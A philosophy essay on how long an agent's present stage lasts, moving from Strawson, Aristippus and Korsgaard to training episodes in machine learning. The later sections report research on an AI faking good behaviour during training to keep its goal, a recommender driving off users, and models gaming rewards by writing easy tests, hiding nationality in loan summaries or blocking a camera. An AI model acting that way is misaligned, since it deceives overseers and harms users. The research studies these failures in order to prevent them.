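On Strawson's view, something more than an experience ends at the boundary, which would make the boundary look much less arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, he calls James's comparison of consciousness to a stream "inept" because consciousness is always stalling and starting again. In his London Review of Books essay *The Sense of the Self*, he suggests that unbroken periods of experience last between a fraction of a second and a few seconds.

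Strawson's selves exist only while there is experience, so most of them are just as brief. Shoemaker, reviewing Strawson's book *Selves*, explains that these "thin subjects" are distinct from the human beings whose lives they occur in. Strawson compares them to "pearls on a string", a phrase quoted in *The Necklace View of the Self* (2019). They exist one at a time, and each is a distinct thing, though some may last longer than others.

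This is the best case for letting experience set the boundary, because the boundary becomes the end of the subject rather than a limit on what the subject can take in. If I give something up now for a benefit ten seconds away, the self that gives it up is gone before the benefit arrives, and another self enjoys it. Schroer similarly challenges philosophers who think of a person as a series of connected stages to explain what reason the stage that dreads tomorrow's pain has to think of that pain as its own, if a different stage will suffer it. Breaks between selves would also mean that concern covers one block of time after another instead of a window that moves continuously.

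The resulting boundary differs from that of the specious present, which Strawson estimates lasts about 0.3 seconds. One of his selves might last several seconds and so span many specious presents. Whether experience has such breaks is also disputed. *The Necklace View of the Self* combines Strawson's pearls with Dainton's account of consciousness as continuous, and if experience is continuous, gaps can't mark where one self ends and the next begins.

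Strawson's account of his own life is even less helpful to a defender of present-stage concern. *Against Narrativity* distinguishes "Diachronic" people, who naturally think of their present self as having existed in the further past and as going to exist in the further future, from "Episodic" people, who don't. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He remembers, from the inside, falling out of a boat and the water rushing up toward him. He knows this happened to the same human being, but has no sense that it happened to the self now remembering it.

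Although Strawson believes that selves are very short-lived, he still cares about his future. He places his practical concern for it "within the normal human range (low end)" and regards it as biologically grounded. He can feel this concern directly, without any significant sense that his present self will be there to benefit.

In *Why I have no future*, Strawson argues that an instant death he neither foresaw nor felt would take nothing from him, because a person's future is not a possession that anyone can take away. He thinks this is as true for Diachronic people as for Episodic ones, so it doesn't depend on how long selves last. He also says that someone can accept it while having strong preferences about how their life goes if it continues, whereas an agent with present-stage concern has such preferences only about the next few moments.

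Only one passage in the essay describes something like present-stage concern. Strawson writes that when he was severely depressed, he wanted the present to stop no matter what, with no thought for the future. He treats this as a problem for his view and wonders whether depression had made him irrational.

A defender of the boundary could answer that Strawson's everyday concern for his future is a biological fact that gives him no reason to have it, just as the visceral feeling of hunger doesn't prove that we ought to eat. But this reply only removes a piece of evidence against the boundary. The defender still has to show that concern should stop where the self stops. Even if each of my selves lasts only three seconds, the human being lasts longer, and a self can care about what happens to that human being as it can care about a friend.

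*Spectator to One's Own Life* instead criticises Strawson's reliance on his own report of what his life is like, and argues that a life without a sense of oneself as extended through time would probably be fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. This may be a good reason not to want such a life, but it is not evidence that selves last longer than Strawson thinks.

### The specious present on the four tests

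The specious present is more determinate than the spread of estimates suggests. If the stage begins at noon, all seven estimates lead the agent to refuse the gains that arrive after five minutes, eight hours and a year, and a vague fringe of a second or two would not change that. The estimates differ only on the gain that arrives after one second. The three shortest exclude it, the three longest include it, and Lockwood's range begins at exactly one second. The research gives no single answer for offers that pay off within about twelve seconds.

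It also does fairly well on independence, since how much a person can take in at once doesn't depend on how far ahead they care. What someone cares about may still have some effect on the boundary, because people can make one version of an ambiguous figure last longer by attending to it, and absorption in something may change how long the specious present lasts. Even so, this account doesn't define the present as whatever the agent cares about.

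The specious present fails the test of relevance, unless something like Strawson's account of the self is true and concern ought to follow the self. Unlike midnight, the specious present marks a real difference in experience, but the difference is in what a subject can experience together, and pains on either side of the boundary hurt equally.

How much an agent can do within its present depends on which estimate of the present's length is right. A simple response can fit into a third of a second. In an experiment James reports, the physiologist Sigmund Exner reacted to a spark with his foot in an average of 0.184 seconds. Comparing four offers takes longer than a third of a second, and probably longer than three seconds. James imagined a consciousness like a "glow-worm spark" that lights up only the point it covers. He thought such a being might still choose the right policy if the mechanism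 behind its thoughts produced them in a rational order, but it would never glimpse all the grounds for its choice. An agent whose specious present lasts about a second is a little better off. It can feel the relief that follows a quick movement, but when it reaches a decision that took a minute to work out, most of the deliberation lies outside its present.

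## One deliberation or one action as the present

One of the oldest suggestions about how long the present lasts comes from Aristippus of Cyrene, a pleasure-loving Greek philosopher in Socrates' circle. According to the Roman writer Aelian, quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *Live for the Moment* (2019), Aristippus advised people to keep their minds on the day, and within it on "that part of the day in which one is acting or thinking". He said that only the present is ours, because the past has gone and the future may never come. If we treat this advice as a definition, the present lasts as long as the current action or thought and has no fixed length in seconds.

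### Aristippus and the cup of wine

Lampe's *The Birth of Hedonism* (2015) supports this reading. Suppose Aristippus is drinking with Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse. Aristippus's present consists of the wine, the conversation and singing, and the courtesan beside him on the couch. Lampe suggests that these might seem more real to him than tomorrow because they are more vivid than any worry about whether Dionysius will still favour him, and because he has more control over them, since he only has to reach for the wine to enjoy it. However, vividness and control both fade gradually. The walk home is less vivid than the wine but more vivid than next week, so neither reason explains why the present should end exactly when the party does.

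Aristippus can't have meant an instant. O'Keefe (2002), in *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern*, points out that even someone reaching for water to quench their thirst is concerned with something a few seconds away. Athenaeus, the other main source for the saying, adds that Aristippus called pleasant living "unitemporal". Translators often render the Greek word as "momentary", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cyrenaics* considers this a mistake. It takes the word to mean that a pleasure remains the same pleasure for as long as someone experiences it, however long that is. On this reading, the present would last all evening if the pleasure did.

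Aristippus himself probably did not care only about his present stage. Lampe compares the saying to exercises that the Stoics Seneca and Marcus Aurelius used to calm themselves, though they did not believe that only the present mattered. Mouroutsou, in *Aristippus of Cyrene, Pleasure and the Present*, similarly describes a therapeutic policy of focusing on the present. In one anecdote, Aristippus explains his fear during a storm at sea by saying that he had a happy life at stake. Lampe doubts that the wording is authentic but finds it plausible that Aristippus valued such a life. An agent that cared only about its current activity would not mind losing the years after it.

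### Agent-stages

A modern version of this candidate is the agent-stage, a segment just long enough to deliberate and act. The term comes from *Prudence and Perdurance*, which holds that agent-stages, not whole persons, have reasons for action. The paper also defends prudence, so anyone who uses agent-stages to limit an agent's concern to its present stage is rejecting the paper's conclusion.

Agent-stages pass the test of capacity almost by definition, because each one ends only when the agent has finished what it was doing. A thirsty person can notice a glass, decide to drink, reach for it and feel better within one stage of perhaps ten seconds. A day-long block, by contrast, may end halfway through a decision.

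Treating one action as the present gives the agent a reason to act only if the action lasts long enough to include its benefit. If the action is *reaching for the glass*, it ends when the hand closes around the glass, and the relief comes too late. The relief is included if the action is *having a drink*. The agent makes the same movements in both cases, so whether the relief falls within the present depends on how we describe the action.

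The end of an action also seems a more sensible place for concern to stop than midnight. People often put up with something unpleasant to finish a task, and a present that lasts until the task is done includes both the effort and the reward. But many rewards come later, as when someone studies for an exam. And a cramp that strikes just after I finish writing a sentence will hurt as much as one that strikes just before. Finishing the sentence matters to me as a writer, but it's hard to see why it should matter when I'm deciding which cramp to avoid.

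### Korsgaard's argument

Some philosophers think that the connection between acting and the future is strong enough to rule out an agent that belongs only to the present. Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, sets out to show that I have practical reasons to regard myself as the same agent as the person who will later occupy my body, even if Parfit is right that no deep metaphysical fact makes us the same. Part of the argument runs as follows:

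1. What makes someone a single agent at any one time is practical: they have to act, and they have only one body to act with.
2. To choose among their desires, an agent must identify with some principle or way of choosing, which supplies their reasons.
3. What they identify with need not be something present.
4. The choice of any action, however trivial, takes the agent some way into the future.
5. So "no clear content can be given to the idea of a merely present self".

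Korsgaard supports the claim about unity at a time with the case of people who have lost the main connection between the two halves of their brain. One such man tried to hug his wife with one arm while his other arm shoved her away. If the two halves of your brain sent conflicting signals to your limbs, you would get nothing done until the conflict ended. Korsgaard concludes that the need to act is enough to make you one agent, without a soul or any other separate subject.

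This need for agreement does not extend far through time. The same hand can't push and embrace at once, but it can push at noon and embrace ten minutes later. Korsgaard accepts that one body could be a series of agents, each unified only at one moment, and relies on the later steps of her argument to connect them. Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, likewise finds it plausible that having one indivisible body unifies a person at a single moment, but far less plausible that it unifies a person over time.

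An agent that cares only about its present stage can also meet the requirement to identify with a way of choosing. "Do whatever makes this stage go best" is a principle that can overrule even the agent's strongest desire. For example, an agent whose present lasts one minute might resist scratching an itch because scratching would make the rest of the minute worse.

Korsgaard is right that an agent's reasons need not come from something present. This answers the claim that a present self *must* care only about present satisfaction, but it leaves open whether some agent could. Korsgaard argues that, to the extent that people see themselves as carrying out a plan of life, they need to identify with their future in order to be what they are now. This need does not arise for an agent without such a plan.

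Bělohrad argues that many real people have no project that lasts to the end of their lives. A project requires a person to identify with the future selves who will work on it, as members of the same "project team", but few projects last a lifetime. A teenager planning next summer doesn't have to identify with the old man who will have his body in sixty years. Bělohrad also cites an experiment in which 14- and 15-year-olds treated $1,000 due in a year as worth $343 now, while adults aged 26 to 30 treated it as worth $442. These figures are weaker evidence, because they show that people discount the future but not that their projects end before their lives do. Still, Korsgaard's argument depends on projects that reach the end of life, and it is easy to imagine a person who has none.

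That leaves the claim that any choice takes the agent some way into the future. This seems true of every ordinary action, and O'Keefe's glass of water is a good example. But if an action takes one minute, it follows only that the agent's present must last at least a minute, not that the agent must also care about the next minute.

The conclusion therefore depends on what a "merely present self" is. If it is an agent that exists for only an instant, Korsgaard's argument supports the objection that a time-slice is too short to act. This may be all Korsgaard intended, since a footnote describes the argument as one against a "momentary agent". But an agent that lives for a minute and cares only about that minute is not momentary. It has time to choose and act, and nothing about what it wants is obviously unclear.

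In the same footnote, Korsgaard suggests that even the idea of a momentary experience is suspect, because pain is worse when you have been in pain for a long time. This doesn't require an agent to care about anything beyond its present stage either. A toothache at noon may be harder to bear because it began at breakfast, but an agent could want relief from the noon toothache, including whatever makes it harder to bear, without caring about what happened at breakfast.

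A better reply for Korsgaard is that many actions last far longer than a minute. Careers, friendships and family life are among the things that matter most to people, and each takes years. If pursuing a career is something a person is doing now, a present that lasts as long as the current action could last for decades.

### Actions inside actions

A novelist who presses a key at noon is also writing a sentence, a chapter and a book. Suppose the keypress takes a fifth of a second, and she will finish the sentence in a minute, the chapter in two weeks and the book in eighteen months. If her present ends with the keypress, she refuses all four offers at noon. If it ends with the sentence, she accepts only the gain that comes after one second. If it ends with the chapter, she refuses only the gain that comes after a year, and if it ends with the book, she accepts all four.

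Aristippus's advice has the same problem. It covers both the day and a part of the day, and both thinking and acting. Someone on a two-hour walk might spend a minute of it thinking about dinner, and the advice doesn't settle whether the present is the walk or the thought. Deliberations can also contain other deliberations. The novelist may be choosing a word while she decides how to end the chapter and whether to finish the book.

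One way to choose among nested actions is to take the shortest. When I raise my arm, my temporal parts that last a second, an hour and a year all raise their arms. Dietz suggests that the most basic action belongs to the shortest-lived part that counts as raising its arm, or as performing the even smaller actions that make up the raising. But those smaller actions might last only a fraction of a second, which is too short for the agent to deliberate. Dietz is also asking which actions make up the others, and answering that doesn't settle where concern should stop.

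The present could instead last as long as the agent's longest action. Writing the book is part of the novelist's career, and her career may be part of how she means to spend her life. Her present would then last until she dies, and caring only about her present stage would be hard to tell apart from prudence.

Long actions, such as writing a novel, are also more than a series of short ones. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, describes "temporally unified" activities, in which the agent takes each step because of its place in the whole. A novelist may mention a locked drawer in one sentence because a character will open it in the last chapter. Someone following a trail of breadcrumbs only responds to whatever comes next, and so has no such reason for each step.

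Ferrero adds a requirement that agents with short presents would struggle to meet. If you intend to carry out a long activity, you should believe that you will go on approving of it until the end, as long as you remain able to do it. A novelist whose concern ended with each sentence would have little reason to believe this, because her later stages would care about their own sentences and would help with the book only if they happened to enjoy it. So she couldn't reasonably intend to write the book, even if she could write one good sentence after another.

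Sergio Tenenbaum gives extended actions an even larger role. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), he argues that a theory of instrumental rationality should start from people's pursuit of ends over time, not from their preferences at each moment. A person can be irrational over a year without being irrational at any moment in it. For instance, someone who wants to write a book may have a good reason to take each day off, since no single day makes the difference, and yet never write it.

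If this is right, we can't judge how well people act by looking only at their shortest actions. But Tenenbaum's view doesn't pick out one long action as the current one, because writing a chapter and writing a book both take time. Long actions also have gaps, since we say that a novelist is writing a book even while she is asleep or on holiday. If her present stage lasts until she finishes the book, it presumably includes the holiday, and she must care about a sunburn that has nothing to do with her writing. If we leave out the gaps, her present consists of scattered working hours, and a headache matters to her at her desk but not at lunch.

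### Counting only decisions

Many utilitarians have a similar problem. They hold that an act is right if no alternative would have better results, so they must say what the alternatives are. These are other ways to spend a minute if the act is writing a sentence, or two years if it is writing a book. In *The Alternatives and Consequences of Actions* (1966), the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström argued that the same act can count as right or wrong depending on which set of alternatives we compare it with.

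Hector-Neri Castañeda raised a related difficulty in *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968). Suppose that the best thing you can do for a sick neighbour is to both call a doctor and unlock the door. If you ought to do both, it seems to follow that you ought to call the doctor. But if you ought to do only what has better results than every alternative, calling the doctor would have to be better than doing both, and it isn't. A natural response is to compare only mutually exclusive acts that cover the same stretch of time. This removes the contradiction but leaves open which stretch of time to use.

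Dietz describes a case where what someone should do depends on whether we evaluate their choices together or separately. You choose between plan A and plan B now, and again later. Following plan B both times has the best outcome, following plan A both times has the second-best, and switching between them is bad. If we evaluate the two choices together, you should follow plan B both times. But if we evaluate only the first choice, and you will in fact follow plan A later, you should start with plan A. Dietz concludes that people can have reasons to perform a whole set of actions, and notes that Hedden has criticised the similar idea that sequences of actions can be rational or irrational.

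Hedden prefers a smaller unit. In *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012), he argues that an agent's options at a time are the decisions it can make at that time. You can decide to swim across a river, but whether you reach the other side depends on the current and your stamina. An account of what you ought to do, given what you believe, shouldn't recommend something you may not realize you can't do. Treating options as decisions also makes the problem of nesting look easier. The novelist can decide to write a sentence or a whole book in a moment, so nobody needs to compare an option that lasts a minute with one that lasts two years.

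This may well be right as a theory of what people choose between, but it doesn't give a useful length for the present. If the present lasts only while the agent makes up its mind, all the effects of the decision come after the present ends. At noon, the agent wouldn't care what it would lose or gain by accepting an offer, and it would be as indifferent as an instantaneous agent, unless it enjoyed deciding. Including the deliberation only adds time before the choice, so the agent could think for ten minutes about which offer to accept and still not care what would follow from any of them.

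Alternatively, the present could cover the whole action the agent is deciding on. The agent can then have a stake in the outcome, but the present again has no fixed length, since the agent can decide to press a key, write a sentence or write a book.

### What the agent can settle now

Another possible repair is to extend the present to whatever the agent can settle now, but an agent can settle something in several ways. Ferrero observes that we can make plans for the distant future now but can't directly carry them out now. To accomplish anything later, we have to rely either on the effects of what we do now or on what we ourselves do later.

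If settling something means forming a plan to do it, someone who decides on a career at twenty has settled what they will be doing at forty, and their present lasts at least twenty years. The present may be just as long if settling something means starting a process that needs no further help. Once the agent pays for the gains offered at noon, they are certain to arrive, so paying settles what will happen in a year. All four gains would then belong to the agent's present, and it would accept all four offers, just as a temporally neutral agent does.

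A much stricter definition would include only what happens before the agent can change its mind. Someone swinging a bat reaches a point where it is too late to stop, and the rest of the swing follows from what they have already done. This gives the present a fairly definite length that doesn't depend on how we describe the action. But that length is probably a fraction of a second, far too short for anyone to compare four offers.

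Ferrero's account of why people stick to their intentions suggests a length between these extremes. Deliberation takes time and effort, so people who have made up their minds normally treat the question as closed. Ferrero thinks it is irrational for them to abandon an intention if they think their capacity for deliberation is scarce and still trust their earlier conclusion, unless they adopt another intention they consider equally well supported. The present might therefore last until it makes sense to reopen the question.

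But people have many closed questions at once. At noon, the novelist may consider what to cook settled until this evening, and where to live settled for the next five years. If her present lasts until she should think again, it has one length for dinner and another for housing. And a frictionless deliberator, which can work everything out again instantly and without effort, does not need to treat any question as closed.

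### Letting the agent's aims decide

If someone asks the novelist what she is doing, she will probably give a single answer, such as "writing a book". Perhaps her current action is the one she has in mind. A typist copying her manuscript might press the same keys in the same order while attending only to the line in front of him. His current action would end with that line, while hers would continue until the book was finished. Since their finger movements are the same, the difference must come from their aims.

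Defining the present by the agent's aim differs slightly from defining it as whatever he cares about. The typist aims only to finish the line, but he may care a great deal about his retirement. It would then be a substantive truth that his concern extends beyond his present. In this respect, the definition by aims is better than the one that gave thirteen-year-old Jeremy a present lasting until he was seventy.

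This candidate fails the test of independence because what an agent aims at depends on how far ahead it cares. An agent that cares only about the next minute has no reason to start anything longer, so its actions last about a minute, and so does its present. If another agent cares about the next two years and starts a book that will take that long, its present lasts two years. By this standard, both agents care only about their present stage, and neither is mistaken about how long that stage is. We can't work out the length of the present from their aims without first knowing how far ahead they care.

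On O'Keefe's preferred interpretation of the Cyrenaics, the school that Aristippus founded, a person's goal is whatever particular pleasure they want at the moment, such as the pleasure of having this drink now, and the goal changes whenever their desires do. This similarly suggests that the present lasts as long as whatever the person wants to enjoy, whether that is a drink or a summer by the sea.

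Bělohrad finds a similar problem in Korsgaard's analogy between persons and states. Korsgaard claims that people who occupy the same territory need to form a state, much as the psychological functions that occupy one body need to form a person. Bělohrad replies that if "the same territory" just means an area where people already cooperate, the claim is trivial. If it means a region with independent boundaries, there are counterexamples, such as the division of Czechoslovakia in 1993. The same objection could apply to "the same action". If it means whatever period the agent's aims already unite, the agent can't use it to decide how far ahead to aim. If it has independent boundaries, we still need to find out what sets them.

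Some activities don't have an end for the agent to aim at. In *The Pleasure of Presence*, Roochnik (2024) argues that Aristippus enjoyed being absorbed in whatever he was doing, and gives the example of two carpenters working on a house. One keeps looking at the clock and wants each task to be over, while the other is so absorbed that time seems to pass quickly. On Roochnik's account, a pleasurable activity is complete at every moment, so it doesn't have to reach a conclusion as building a house does. The absorbed carpenter seems to follow Aristippus's advice perfectly, but nothing in her enjoyment determines when her present should end. She is surprised when her shift is over, because someone else decided when it would finish.

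## Episodes set from outside as the present

The absorbed carpenter stops when her employer ends the shift. Designers of machine-learning systems set similar limits. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. The designer usually divides this experience into episodes, each treated as one unit for reward. An episode might be a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The current episode would be a convenient fixed block for an agent that cares only about its present stage, because someone else has already chosen where it ends.

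Designers have a practical reason to want such an agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a system that recommends articles and earns reward for predicting what users will click. It can earn more reward by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. Losing those users helps only with later predictions, so an agent that cares only about the current one has no motive to drive them away.

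Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training. An AI that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time might behave well until training is over, so that nobody changes its goal, and then go after the coins more freely. An AI that wants coins only in the current episode gains nothing by waiting.

### The episode a designer names and the episode training creates

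Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game, that the designer calls an episode and rewards at the end. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". Punishing a model here means adjusting it to make it less likely to repeat the behavior.

Suppose training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. The incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect how training changes the model. But it may be much shorter, and what the designer calls an "episode" doesn't determine its length.

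Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point of reward for itself (defecting) and giving 10 points to the next day's agent (cooperating). The designer calls each day an episode. Over a hundred days, an agent that always defects collects 100 points, and one that always cooperates collects 990. The higher total does not guarantee that training favours cooperation, but if it did, the incentivized episode would be longer than a day.

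According to Carlsmith, simple policy-gradient methods learn to defect. These methods make an action more likely the more reward follows it. On a day that begins with a gift from the day before, cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns 11. On a day without a gift, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns one point more either way, and these methods give today's action no credit for tomorrow's reward.

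Carlsmith is less sure what happens when the agent can't tell which kind of day it is. A gift then makes the day's reward higher than expected, which might strengthen whatever habits tend to produce gifts. But on average this shouldn't matter if each adjustment uses only the same day's reward. The gift arrives whatever the agent does that day, so its effects on the two actions cancel out over many days, leaving only the extra point for defecting.

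### Playing against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues had already tested a game of this kind. At each step, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings a whole point at the next step, which produces these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

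An agent that always cooperates earns 0 at every step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The researchers set each basic learning method to count only the current step's reward, so an agent that learned as intended would defect. Agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method almost always defected.

Q-learning was less reliable. It keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action, and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the agent's last move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent tends to repeat its last move. The first defection after a run of cooperation earns 1/2 and each further defection earns −1/2, so the average for defecting soon falls. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time, with both averages close to −0.07. This happened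 only when the researchers started the agent with an invented memory of a defection that had gone badly and with cooperation as its previous move. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

Population-based training produced cooperation more readily. It trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated, even though the method that trained each one still counted only the current step's reward. The payoffs in the table partly explain why. If all the agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, more than any of the others. At the next step, its earlier defection lowers its payoff to −1/2, while the others still earn 0. Selection therefore favours a defector for one step and works against it afterwards.

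In Carlsmith's simpler example of the same effect, a designer creates a thousand agents, has each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and keeps the one that does best in the last game. If agents could do better in the last game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection would favour agents that sacrificed them. Researchers who try many training methods and keep whatever works best add another layer of selection, though Carlsmith expects its influence to be weak.

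Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix this by moving the agents between copies of the game, so that each agent's cooperation benefited a different agent. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen with plain policy gradients in most set-ups, but with ten agents and selection after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The fix worked poorly in a simulation of the article recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further.

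In all of these experiments, the designers treated a single step as the episode. With plain policy gradients, the incentivized episode was also a single step, but population-based training could make it longer. Q-learning is harder to classify, because the reward that one cooperative move produces goes to the next move, which is usually cooperative too. Q-learning agents cooperated even though they gave no weight to the next step's reward, so an agent may serve its later stages without caring about them.

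### The objection that the second concept is confused

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's report argued that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith introduces it as a span of time and says we know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure the model to care about anything beyond it. The commenter replies that a definition can specify which events create the incentives, but not what they incentivize. For example, designers might deliver every reward within ten minutes but reward the model for signs that it cares about next year. With good enough tools for reading its internal workings, they could reward the concern itself. Nothing that happens next year would affect the training, but the training would push the model to care about next year as directly as any training could.

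Carlsmith had noticed similar cases. A company might want an AI to pursue the company's long-term profits, and so reward it today for actions that seem likely to raise profits over many years. If the overseers judge well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. Carlsmith agrees that it would then be natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards this goal. But the goal still counts as reaching beyond the episode, because the future profits themselves never influence the training.

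The objection defeats the claim that something follows *by definition* about what training teaches a model to care about, but it doesn't show that the boundary is meaningless. Events after the ten minutes fall outside the span that training rewards if changing them, with everything earlier kept the same, would not have changed any of the adjustments that training made. Similarly, another comment on Carlsmith's report suggests that an episode covers roughly everything on a causal path from an agent's action to its reward.

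The span that passes this causal test may not match the span the model learns to care about. The first commenter's suggested name, the *incentivizing* episode, makes this clearer. The causal version is more promising for fixing the length of the present, since it can be identified without first finding out what the model cares about.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* turns the company's approach into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

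*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ the reward for the next, and so on to the end of the episode. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Setting γ to 0 leaves only *r*₁. MONA then adds an approval score, *a*, so that the agent learns to maximise *r*₁ + *a*. The score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for later steps, and the overseer makes it without seeing how things turn out.

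An agent trained in this way might accept all four offers at noon. Suppose an offer takes 1 unit from the agent now and gives it 5 in a year. The later gain adds nothing to the current step's reward, but if the overseer foresees it and gives 3 points of approval, accepting earns a net reward of 2 points. If the overseer sees no value in the offer, the agent refuses. So an agent can make far-sighted choices even though training rewards only the current step, and we can't infer the length of its present from its choices alone.

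The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for software and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It received high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. Under MONA, it received less reward but wrote better code.

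In another setting, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the wording of the summary. In one example, it described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, that model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

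In the remaining experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and push both in, earning two points. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

These results depend on keeping later outcomes out of the approval score. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based the approval score on the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Training still optimised only one step, but the action now affected its reward through the decision, so the span that training rewarded included the decision.

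*MONA* also considers a rolling window of several steps. It notes that rewards beyond the current window can still have an indirect effect, because they shape what the agent will do at later steps, some of which fall inside the window. This does not happen with a horizon of one step, because each step is a block of its own.

### Token, reply, conversation or task

What should count as an episode is less obvious for a language model. It could be a token (a word or part of a word), a reply, a conversation, or, for a model that can use a computer, a task that takes hours. Each of these has a recognisable end, but training can take into account what happens after it.

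| Unit | Where it ends | How training could reach further |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The model has produced one word or part of a word | Errors on later tokens adjust the computation behind earlier ones |
| Reply | The user can respond | A score for the whole conversation gives credit to earlier replies |
| Conversation | The user leaves | A later conversation earns reward by using notes from this one, and the notes get some of the credit |
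| Whole task | The model hands over its work | Designers keep the models that do best on later tasks |

The token is the easiest unit to test. Language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing texts, but Carlsmith warns that this training can still reward them for looking further ahead. While predicting one token, the model computes internal information that it can reuse for later tokens. When a later prediction is wrong, training can adjust the earlier computation too.

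Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters by blocking those adjustments. In their "myopic training", the model could still use earlier information, but errors on later tokens no longer affected how it produced that information. A small model, GPT-2, had an error score of 3.40 with myopic training and 3.28 with ordinary training, so the myopic version typically gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability. A version that couldn't use earlier information at all scored 5.33. GPT-2 therefore gained much more from reusing work it had done to predict earlier tokens than from preparing for later ones, though preparation mattered more in larger models.

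Two years later, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training worsened predictions much more. Their very small models, trained on children's stories, had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it, so the myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability. Both kinds of model represented the grammatical features about equally well, so grammar did not explain the difference. The results show that training can reward computation for later tokens, but how much depends on the text and the model.

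These results don't show that models usually plan what to write. In Gemma 2, a larger language model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions were not the most useful for guessing the next few tokens. They conclude that this look-ahead is mostly a by-product of predicting the immediate next token.

Rhyme provides better evidence of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". It already represented this word before it began the second line, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues explain in *What's the plan?* (2026). When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that representation, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up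 to it.

Maar and colleagues then tested 23 other models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Altering a model's internal state at the end of the first line usually changed the rhyme at the end of the second, along with some of the words before it. They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had led up to that rhyme.

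Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. In their tests of Qwen-3 models, the largest model they analysed in detail often wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant". But when the models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance without choosing the earlier words to suit it. Different methods may partly explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues could detect a slight tendency across many couplets, whereas Hanna and Ameisen looked for the mechanism by which a planned word shapes the words before it. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models prepared mainly for the next few tokens when completing sequences that followed grammar-like rules, but prepared further ahead when finding a path through a network.

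So ordinary training does not make the token the incentivized episode, although myopic training can. It doesn't follow that the model *cares* about later tokens. Preparing for a rhyme is part of how the model computes its output, and a model could do it without wanting anything.

For longer units, how long the present lasts depends on how the designers assign reward. For example, a model might work on a separate programming task each day and be able to leave notes for the next day. Writing good notes takes time from today's work, making it slightly worse, but makes tomorrow's work much better. If the designers score each day separately and give no credit for later results, a simple policy-gradient method will discourage note-writing, as it discourages cooperation in Carlsmith's daily choice. If they reward the total for a week, the same method can encourage it.

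### What the model cares about and when it expects to stop

Even when training rewards only what happens within a fixed period, the model may care about a longer one. Suppose the reward depends only on how many coins a model collects in ten minutes. The model might learn to value only the coins it gets in those ten minutes, or coins it gets at any time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected creatures for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, even though some people now care about the world that far ahead.

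Carlsmith also suggests that goals may not come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem could want the problem solved, with no deadline. It might then spend its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, if that seemed more likely to work. Training would penalise the letter, because it earns no reward, but it wouldn't penalise the goal as long as the model worked on the maths.

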